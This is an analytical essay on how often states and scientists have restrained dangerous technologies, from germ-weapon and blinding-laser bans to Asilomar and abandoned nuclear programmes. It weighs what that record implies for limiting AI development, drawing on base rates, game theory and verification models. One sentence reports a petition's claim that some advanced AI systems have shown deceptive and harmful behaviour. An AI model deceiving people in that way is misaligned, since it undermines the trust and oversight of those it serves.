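# How often have countries restrained dangerous technologies before they did harm?

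## The question and how it can be answered

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes chosen not to develop, hold, deploy or use a technology within their reach, because they feared what it would do. Such a choice is restraint, whether or not it is written into a treaty. Examples range from medieval attempts to forbid the crossbow to the twentieth-century treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the debate about artificial intelligence, people often cite this history to argue that states and developers will coordinate on AI because they have coordinated on dangerous technologies before.

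Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that the world has built guardrails before and "can do so again", noting that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former president of Ireland and a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025), a petition for binding international limits, has the longest list of precedents. It names eight agreements and concludes that cooperation on high-stakes risks is "entirely achievable". *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked AI companies for a six-month halt, lists technologies and practices it says society had already paused,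 namely human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics.

In 2026 people building AI began to ask for limits on it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, which he would measure by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Whether such proposals have any precedent is therefore a practical question.

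Five cases are especially well known. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The nuclear test bans, beginning with a 1963 treaty, restrict the explosions states use to test nuclear warheads. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974, biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced from different organisms, until they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California the following year.

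The five cases differ in what they restrict. Only the agreements on germ weapons and blinding lasers ban a weapon outright; the test bans restrict only the testing of warheads. The Montreal Protocol dealt with pollution from civilian products such as refrigerators and spray cans, and Asilomar dealt with research. The cases also differ in how far the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has valuable peaceful uses as well as dangerous or military ones. Biology is close to the dual-use extreme. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalled that earlier efforts at control even considered restricting breweries, because the equipment that makes beer can also make biological weapons. A laser built to blind has hardly any other purpose, though lasers in general have many. The harm from ozone-destroying chemicals was an unwanted side effect.

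### What the argument assumes

The past supports the claim about AI only if restraint came early, lasted, and required the parties to give something up, and if AI resembles the cases in which all this happened.

Timing matters because the people asking for limits on AI want them before a catastrophe, and precedents in which states acted only after one give them little support. Lewis, who doubts that an AI agreement is near, traces a generation of arms agreements to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The crisis was a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger plain to decision-makers. If agreements usually need a warning shot, the precedents show how states act after one, and nobody can guarantee that AI will produce one before it causes a catastrophe.

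Countries can also sign an agreement without adhering to it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to control weapons from antiquity onwards and counted an agreement as a success only if it restrained what states did. By that standard few agreements are perfect, since even the better ones have violators and some worked only until technology or politics changed. Adherence depends heavily on verification, the means by which parties check on one another, from satellites to inspections. But the openness that reassures a rival may also reveal where a country's forces are weak.

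When a state gives up a weapon it never much wanted, we learn little about how it would treat one it wants badly. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a weapon controlled, and they observe that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. But they think it is too simple to conclude that states never give up a useful one. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wrote that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. If he is right, cases where states gave up little are fair precedents for AI. They are poor precedents if a few months' lead in AI is worth as much as many governments and investors seem to believe.

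In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars repeatedly noted the same differences between the two technologies. AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or count as they can uranium. Private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz still sees value in the comparison, because it can show which policies that worked for uranium would fail for software, though lessons of that kind give no reason for optimism.

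The argument from history depends on all four assumptions being true. Someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put only about 24 percent on all four together (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). They are probably not independent. States can easily keep a promise that requires no sacrifice, so the agreements that held best may be the ones that required the least. If any assumption is false, history is no longer a reason to expect states to coordinate on AI, though they might still manage to do so without a precedent.

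### Base rates and reference classes

One way to test the claim is to count past cases. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which some outcome occurred, and the cases treated as comparable are the reference class. Suppose, with invented figures, that people once feared twenty new technologies and that states restrained eight of them early. The base rate of early restraint is then 8 in 20, or 40 percent. Suppose also that ten of the twenty had high military value, ten depended on materials or equipment that inspectors could track, and three had both features.

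| Reference class | Technologies | Restrained early | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feared technologies | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| High military value | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Trackable materials or equipment | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Both features | 3 | 1 | 33% |

AI plausibly belongs in every row. Armed forces want it, and training the largest models takes specialised chips that governments could in principle track. So the same history gives 20, 33, 40 or 60 percent, all correctly calculated, depending on which row is used.

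One case belongs to many classes, and each may give a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises for people who define probability as frequency, and Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations run into versions of it, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster does not avoid the problem by describing the 40 percent as a personal judgement.

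The traditional advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the example, that class has three members, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the rate from 33 percent to either 0 or 67. Real classes can be even smaller, and some of the scholars in Hatz's review concede that a comparison with nuclear technology alone rests on a sample of one. An insurer with thousands of policies has less of this difficulty. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one, and a forecast of AI's future is an individual prediction.

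The choice of historical comparison affects which form of governance seems suitable for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. If AI poses serious risks, requires large resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored, Vermeer thinks a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit it. If its risks are minimal, the loose governance of the internet may be enough. If it is both dangerous and easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the closer model. Each comparison depends on a judgement about what AI is like, which people make before they consult any history.

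Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, stressed the difference between permitting people to set their probabilities equal to a base rate and requiring them to do so. Because "dangerous technologies" is such a loose class, forecasters are probably at most permitted to adopt its base rate. They can start from it, but should move away from it if they know something specific about AI.

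The answer also depends on who compiles the list of cases. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists eight agreements, all as successes, so it cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Scharre and Lamberth, who also looked for failures, call arms control "the exception rather than the rule". For instance, states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities but achieved no lasting restraint. Lists can also leave out cases of restraint. Governments have voluntarily cancelled dozens of nuclear weapons programmes, and engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft. Such decisions often produce no treaty, so a survey of treaties alone will miss them.

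### The stages of harm

Early restraint is restraint that parties adopt before a technology has done the harm they mean to prevent. Lawyers call it *ex ante* regulation. Whether restraint counts as early depends on which harm is meant, because harm usually arrives in stages. Foreseen harm has only been predicted, from theory or tests. First harm means the first real victims or damage. Large-scale harm is damage on the scale people feared.

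Three entries on the campaigners' list show that the number of early restraints depends on what "early" means. The United Nations adopted its declaration against human cloning in 2005, when the harm was still only foreseen. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, a quarter of a century after atomic bombs killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The general nuclear war that people feared had not happened, and still has not. By the time states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, land mines had been killing and maiming civilians for decades. One of the three qualifies if "early" means before first harm, and two do if it means before large-scale harm.

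Either definition can be defended. A strict reader will prefer to count only limits set before the first harm, since harm to the first victims often prompts governments to act. Limits on AI may already be too late to pass that test. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* states that some advanced systems have shown deceptive and harmful behaviour. Most limits now under discussion would be early only in relation to large-scale harm. But a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei ranks as the most feasible international agreement, might still come before such weapons claim their first victims.

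Successful early restraint is also hard to tell from a false alarm. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, notes in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that some 60 countries have fully or partly banned human cloning and that no one has verified a cloned human. The bans may have prevented cloning, or few people may have wanted to clone a human in the first place.

### Four kinds of restraint

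People who cite the record often treat four kinds of restraint as one. The first is a treaty, a written promise among states that is usually legally binding. The second is a tacit understanding, in which states restrain themselves mutually without writing anything down. The third is a state's decision to forgo something on its own, whatever others do. The fourth is a moratorium by scientists on their own work, a temporary and often voluntary halt while people assess the risks, like the one the biologists observed before Asilomar.

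Fauchet's example shows how easily these are confused. He lists the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 as a global agreement, but the nuclear powers have never joined a treaty that forbids all of them to use the weapons, including the 2017 treaty. Their restraint is closer to a tacit understanding backed by fear of retaliation. The 2005 declaration on cloning binds no one, and the restrictions come from separate national laws. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites only Asilomar, where scientists acted before governments did, in answer to whether anyone has done "something like this before".

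The difference matters because each kind of restraint can fail in a different way. A state that decides alone doesn't need to trust any other state, but a rival may go ahead with the technology. Treaties can remove that worry if verification works, but Lewis holds that every additional participant makes agreement more difficult, and Scharre and Lamberth likewise find control more feasible when it needs fewer countries. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers domestic regulation more promising than restraint between countries, though not very promising.

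The current proposals for AI draw on several kinds of restraint. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee is a decision by one company, which OpenAI then said it would follow. Pachocki's shared limits look more like a scientists' moratorium, except that the parties are companies competing for the same customers. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. A treaty between governments is weak evidence that rival companies can keep an agreement, and a pause among academic biologists is weak evidence that governments can.

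### Three readings of the record

People who know this history disagree about what it implies for AI, mostly over how early states act, how much they give up and whether they follow the rules. Optimists say that states, including bitter rivals, have repeatedly restrained dangerous technologies, sometimes before disaster, and can do so again. Sceptics say that states act late and give up little, so the record offers little reassurance about a technology as valuable as AI. Others argue that early rules are worthwhile even when states break them, because they leave behind definitions, habits and institutions that make later, stronger restraint easier.

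## The view that history supports optimism

People often respond to proposals for restraint by saying that someone will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. They argue that people can put up barriers by banning some technologies and favouring others, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Keller answers in *Water Above the Ocean* that lakes and glaciers hold some water miles above sea level, because something stands in its way. The metaphor suits both sides, since about 97 percent of the Earth's water is in the ocean. The important questions are how many technologies have been held back and what keeps them held back.

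### Technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has been collecting cases of technological restraint. He listed about 160 candidates and warned that many needed much more analysis. The list was still an "incomplete longlist" when he discussed it in a podcast episode, *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023). He described some of the cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog.

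Some cases of apparent restraint are only delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The weapons are more relevant to AI. Edward Teller, co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material that would poison an area without a nuclear explosion, although no treaty has ever banned it. The United States also decided against nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several schemes for missile defence in space, partly because of the risks and partly because of its treaty commitments. Plans for nuclear-powered aircraft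 failed because of risk and cost.

The nuclear weapons programmes are probably the best evidence on the list. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 of them and abandoned most. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so only about a quarter of these efforts led to a lasting arsenal. President Kennedy said in 1963 that he feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Still, the total includes very different decisions. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, a much greater sacrifice than dropping a plan that never got beyond a study.

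### Why restraint is easy to miss

Maas also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because cases of restraint are less well known than failures. When a state builds a dangerous weapon, the public eventually learns of it, and researchers remember failures of arms control for decades. A weapon that officials considered and dropped gets little attention or leaves no public record. In some cases we may not even realise that a technology was ever a real option.

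Observers can also misread the cases they do find. If a state decided against a promising technology because of its risks, people looking back may assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. People who reason this way will explain away every example of restraint. Maas concludes that the record, though imperfect, is better than one would predict from states' rational interests, and often better than people expected at the time.

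The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, but it does not tell us what the missing cases are like. Some forgotten technologies were probably dropped because they were useless, rather than because anyone restrained them. Violations can also stay hidden. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after it had promised not to, and for years outsiders could not be sure of it. The missing cases therefore include both restraint and cheating, in unknown proportions. That is a good reason to distrust a confident pessimist, but it cannot by itself show that restraint is common.

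### Valuable technologies that people slowed down

One objection to using abandoned weapons as evidence is that nobody wanted them very much. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) looks instead at technologies with substantial economic value and finds many that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She also lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but adds that "maybe these just aren't useful".

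Genetic modification of humans is one of her better examples because it concerns coordination between countries. It might make a country more competitive, yet countries with quite different cultures barely pursue it, without having explicitly agreed not to. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

Grace thinks the pressure to develop valuable technologies is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody is deliberately restraining them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

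She also disputes the idea that coordination always means getting rivals to keep a promise they would rather break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, simply because almost nobody wants to eat it. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, governments might avoid it for the same reason once they understood the danger. She illustrates this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With no further danger, each player does better by building whatever the other does, which makes the game an arms race. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs both players 10 units. One player's expected payoffs are then:

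| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Here each side does best by doing whatever its rival does, so if both hold back, neither gains by switching. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent, a player should always build. But Grace made the payoffs up, and human extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If the disaster costs 1,000 units, the lower limit falls to just under 1 percent. That is below the 5 to 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity that, Grace reports, the median machine learning researcher gave in surveys. The result also depends on what leaders believe about the risk, and a government that thinks the danger negligible still has good reason to race.

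AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has tried to examine such cases more carefully in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This category is much narrower than Maas's, since it excludes projects that their makers cancelled over cost. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has completed three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

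AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) says that geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that by mid-century the world would gain $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. A large country would gain at least tens of billions on its own, so it could benefit even if it paid the full cost, but none has done it. According to the paper, nobody has shown the risks to be small, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented much of the research that might show this.

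The other two cases involve regulation. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Challenge trials might have made the COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until several had passed conventional tests. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this to social norms and to the incentives of regulators, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

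AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is whether any particular person or company had much to gain from the technology. Earlier vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the public, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. Nuclear power's public health benefits are likewise spread across a whole population. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly, and AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Three case studies are also a small sample. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more possible examples, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, but AI Impacts has not investigated them.

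### How treaty advocates use precedent

Some people now use this history to argue for a specific treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs, tracked specialised AI chips and restricted some research, possibly for decades.

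The draft explains its articles by comparison with older agreements. Its preamble follows that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the drafters cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon before it becomes a threat. They think a precedent shows that states can put a measure into practice, but not that the measure would work for AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired the bomb, and North Korea joined and then left. Most people would call that a fairly successful treaty. Scher and colleagues could not accept the same result for superintelligence, because they think a single one built anywhere would endanger everyone. AI Impacts similarly argues that two nuclear power plants are perhaps twice as dangerous as one, whereas one AI system might be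 enough to cause a global disaster. If so, an AI agreement would need better compliance than the precedents achieved.

Three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cited the Soviet-American arms treaties, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol to show that his proposal was not absurd. But he did not want his audience to conclude that it was "a super normal thing" that governments already knew how to do.

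His precedents for restricting research show why he was cautious. The Atomic Energy Act made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, but no binding court decision has settled whether that is constitutional. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, though people often remember this as a pause on the research itself. He also mentioned the Asilomar meeting of biologists. None of these is close to an international ban on research in a large commercial industry, and Scher described verifying such a ban as one of the plan's weak points.

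He gave several other reasons why AI would be harder to restrain. One was the role of private companies, which scholars in Hatz's review also noted. Another was that the same improvements that make AI useful also make it dangerous. The market for ozone-destroying chemicals was worth roughly $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Market size and share value are different measures, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. One difference would make restraint easier, because a superintelligence that nobody can control gives its owner no advantage, unlike a nuclear weapon. That helps only if governments believe it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist.

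### How much the cases prove

The figure of 160 is weaker evidence for optimism than it seems, because Maas collected cases of delay and abandonment of every kind, and many have nothing to do with fear of harm. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet, and conflicts of interest among the French elite ended the country's hovertrain project. These cases show that technologies are not inevitable, but they are not evidence that people can agree to give up a dangerous one.

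In other cases the technology may have been worse than the alternatives. Maas suggested that electric cars lost the American market early in the twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel found this deeply implausible and thought weak batteries were a better explanation, since the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Weak batteries seem more likely to explain most of the result, though the two explanations are hard to separate completely because a car that sells badly also attracts less investment in its batteries. If a technology failed because it was worse than its rivals, its disappearance is no evidence of restraint. The same doubt applies to nuclear aircraft and perhaps to Teller's bomb, which would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any target.

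The essay sorts its abandoned technologies into ten groups, and Maas names treaties as a cause in only two. In most of the others, a single government, army or agency made the choice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty presumably helped to end some nuclear programmes, but so did pressure from powerful allies, as when the United States pushed Taiwan and South Korea to stop in the 1970s. Nobody has that kind of leverage over both the United States and China. If only one of them slowed down, the main effect might be to change who was ahead.

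Some of the abandonments were also temporary. For example, the list includes AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", which others later built. Still, anyone who wants time to make AI safe would be glad of a thirty-year delay.

Maas anticipated much of this criticism. He accepts that the motives are hard to untangle, and that states often dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In other cases the cause was political infighting or instability. But he maintains that in a few cases states held back out of real concern about risks, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure. Those cases are enough to refute the claim that states stop only when a technology doesn't work, but much too few to show that restraint is usual, which he does not claim.

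Maas also concedes that AI lacks much of what made restraint possible before. States found it easier to abandon a technology when it took a long time to develop with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges all of these conditions to be weaker or absent for AI, and thinks it also lacks many of the features that helped states agree on joint bans. AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next, and if one laboratory stops, several others are still working. He recommends studying restraint as a backup strategy, in case slowing or stopping AI proves necessary.

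## The view that states give up little and act late

Sceptics can accept that people have abandoned many technologies and still doubt that rival states will agree to give up one they badly want. They also expect governments to act only after a disaster.

### Weapons worth keeping

People have doubted for nearly a century that states will give up useful weapons. In *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare*, Royse (1928) asked whether law could protect cities from bombers. He reviewed the records of the main conferences on the rules of war since 1856 and concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

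Much of Royse's evidence came from the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907. The delegates banned expanding bullets, which he considered inefficient. In 1899 they also banned dropping explosives from balloons, which were then almost useless for bombing. They kept high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes. The Russian tsar had called the first conference to limit armaments, and the public was enthusiastic, but the 26 governments that attended agreed only to study the question, and the 44 that attended in 1907 agreed that it needed more study.

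Countries also defended whatever suited their own forces. In 1856 the United States refused to abolish privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, because it had a small navy and might need the extra ships. In 1874 Britain rejected proposed rules on irregular troops because they would have favoured countries with conscription.

Royse's explanation was that armed forces judge a weapon by what it can do, and no authority above the state can make them give it up. The only real check he recognised was "social sanction", the minimum standards of a civilisation. By 1928 these standards ruled out skinning prisoners alive, but he doubted that they ruled out bombing a crowded city. He expected states to bomb civilians to break an enemy's morale, and in the Second World War they did. Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on the fear of reprisal, which Royse doubted would deter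 states. If they are right, even a very effective weapon may go unused when the enemy can retaliate in kind.

One of Royse's best examples is weaker than he made it sound. In 1868 governments banned explosive bullets, which no army had yet used in war. The bullets then proved useful in aerial combat during the First World War, and in 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that would have allowed that use. Royse treated this as a reversal of the ban, but he also reported that no power had ratified the 1923 rules.

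In his foreword, he goes further and claims that no state in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. This is hard to refute because states usually sign mutual limits when they expect to gain from them, and a treaty that benefits both sides is not a counterexample, however powerful the weapon. Maas's warning about hindsight applies here too, since a weapon that states gave up has little chance to be shown effective.

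More recent work mostly supports a weaker version of the rule. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviewed attempts to regulate weapons from poison to cluster bombs and concluded that effectiveness may be the most important factor in whether a weapon can be regulated. It distinguished between weapons that can hit enemies who were previously out of reach and weapons that can win a war. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside fortifications and remain lawful against troops despite the burns they cause. Nuclear weapons can win wars, at least against an enemy without them, and the states that own them have refused any specific limit on their use under the laws of war.

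Watts also found exceptions. States have sometimes accepted limits on weapons they had not yet deployed, although he called the connection tenuous. Most states eventually banned landmines and cluster munitions, even though many armies had them. But the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in both, especially resisted the bans. These countries, the largest military powers, found the weapons useful enough to keep, so the bans are almost as much evidence for Royse's rule as against it.

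The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American policy institute, makes the case more bluntly, arguing that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process going. It cites a 1992 book by the strategist Colin Gray, subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*.

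Two agreements are hard to reconcile with such a strong view. In 1922 the leading naval powers limited battleships, then among the most powerful weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements between the superpowers arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so the sacrifice was limited, but they had spent a great deal on the missiles they agreed to destroy and did not consider them useless. A weapon's usefulness therefore cannot be the only factor in whether states agree to limit it.

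### The problem with inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016. If two rivals both armed less, they could often keep the same balance of power and save the money, even if both find the weapons useful. Each may fear that the other will cheat, but a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that countries refuse such inspections because of what else the inspectors would see.

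In their model, country A monitors country B, which has promised not to build a new weapon. A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B is better off keeping its promise. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much about B's defences that A would be better off attacking or building up its own forces than keeping the deal.

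An invented example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs B 4 units a year and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding that year. Success would leave B 100 units better off than if A caught and punished it, so a year of cheating is worth 20 units on average, or 16 after costs. To keep B honest, A offers a reward worth 20 units, such as relief from sanctions. B loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapon, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. If A detects 75 percent of failed attempts, B loses the reward 80 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), an average loss of 16 units. That cancels the gain from cheating, so A must detect at least 75 percent of failed attempts.

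In symbols, B keeps its promise when S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k, where S is the reward, λ the programme's chance of success, τ the detection rate, G the gain from success and k the cost. Coe and Vaynman's own condition also discounts future payoffs.

Now suppose that A's spies and satellites detect only 40 percent of attempts, so inspectors must raise the rate to the 75 percent that A needs. Without inspections, a surprise attack would leave A 30 units worse off than keeping the deal. But inspectors also learn where B is weak, and every 10 percentage points they add to the detection rate make an attack 10 units more attractive to A. Once the rate passes 70 percent, A would rather attack. B therefore cannot safely allow the inspections A needs, and they make no deal, although an agreement that both sides kept would save them the cost of an arms race.

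They could make a deal if the inspections revealed less, so that every 10 points made an attack only 6 units more attractive, or if A had satellites good enough that it did not need inspectors.

| | Detection A needs | Most detection B can safely allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspections | 75% | 70% | No deal |
| Less revealing inspections | 75% | 90% | Deal with inspections |
| Satellites that detect 75% unaided | 75% | No inspections needed | Deal without inspections |

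A more useful weapon makes agreement harder because it increases the temptation to cheat. If success were worth 110 units instead of 100, A would need to detect about 88 percent of attempts. The less revealing inspections could still detect that many. Coe and Vaynman also prove more generally that if inspections reveal nothing of military value, the two sides can always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. Usefulness therefore matters in their model, but it does not alone determine whether the two sides can agree, contrary to what Royse's rule suggests.

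Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, beginning with Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both concealed his weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered Saddam, and that there would then have been no war. This is less certain than they suggest, because a government that already wanted to remove him might have found another reason to invade.

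The naval treaties between the world wars fit the theory better. Battleships were huge and took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could keep track of them and the treaties needed no inspections. Limits on air forces would have needed inspections, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Limits on armies raised a similar problem, since conscription let a country expand its forces quickly. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies.

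During the Cold War, talks on freezing the superpowers' arsenals failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles used narrower inspections. For example, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019.

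By Coe and Vaynman's calculation, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of global military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not the share of arms control failures caused by fear of inspections. The settings are also not a random sample, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety. Still, the same problem appeared in very different circumstances, and Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes it as the technical challenge on which much of the current discussion focuses.

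The theory also offers some hope, because people can make inspections less revealing. Coe and Vaynman suggest using better sensors and neutral inspectors whom both sides trust. They expect open societies to find agreement easier, since their rivals already know more about them. But they expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are difficult to tell apart from civilian technology.

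### Waiting for a disaster

Even some supporters of bans agree that governments usually act late. In April 2026 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for limits on weapons, wrote that such limits often follow horrifying experience with the weapons. It described a cycle of "development, disaster, rebuke and regulation". For example, states restricted incendiary weapons in 1980, after the United States had used napalm extensively in Southeast Asia.

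But many disasters lead to no agreement. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared several crises to find out when a warning shot leads to a treaty. Three were nuclear accidents, and their outcomes differed widely.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people fled. The United States tightened its regulations, and the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other governments studied the accident and reviewed their own safety rules, but signed no treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

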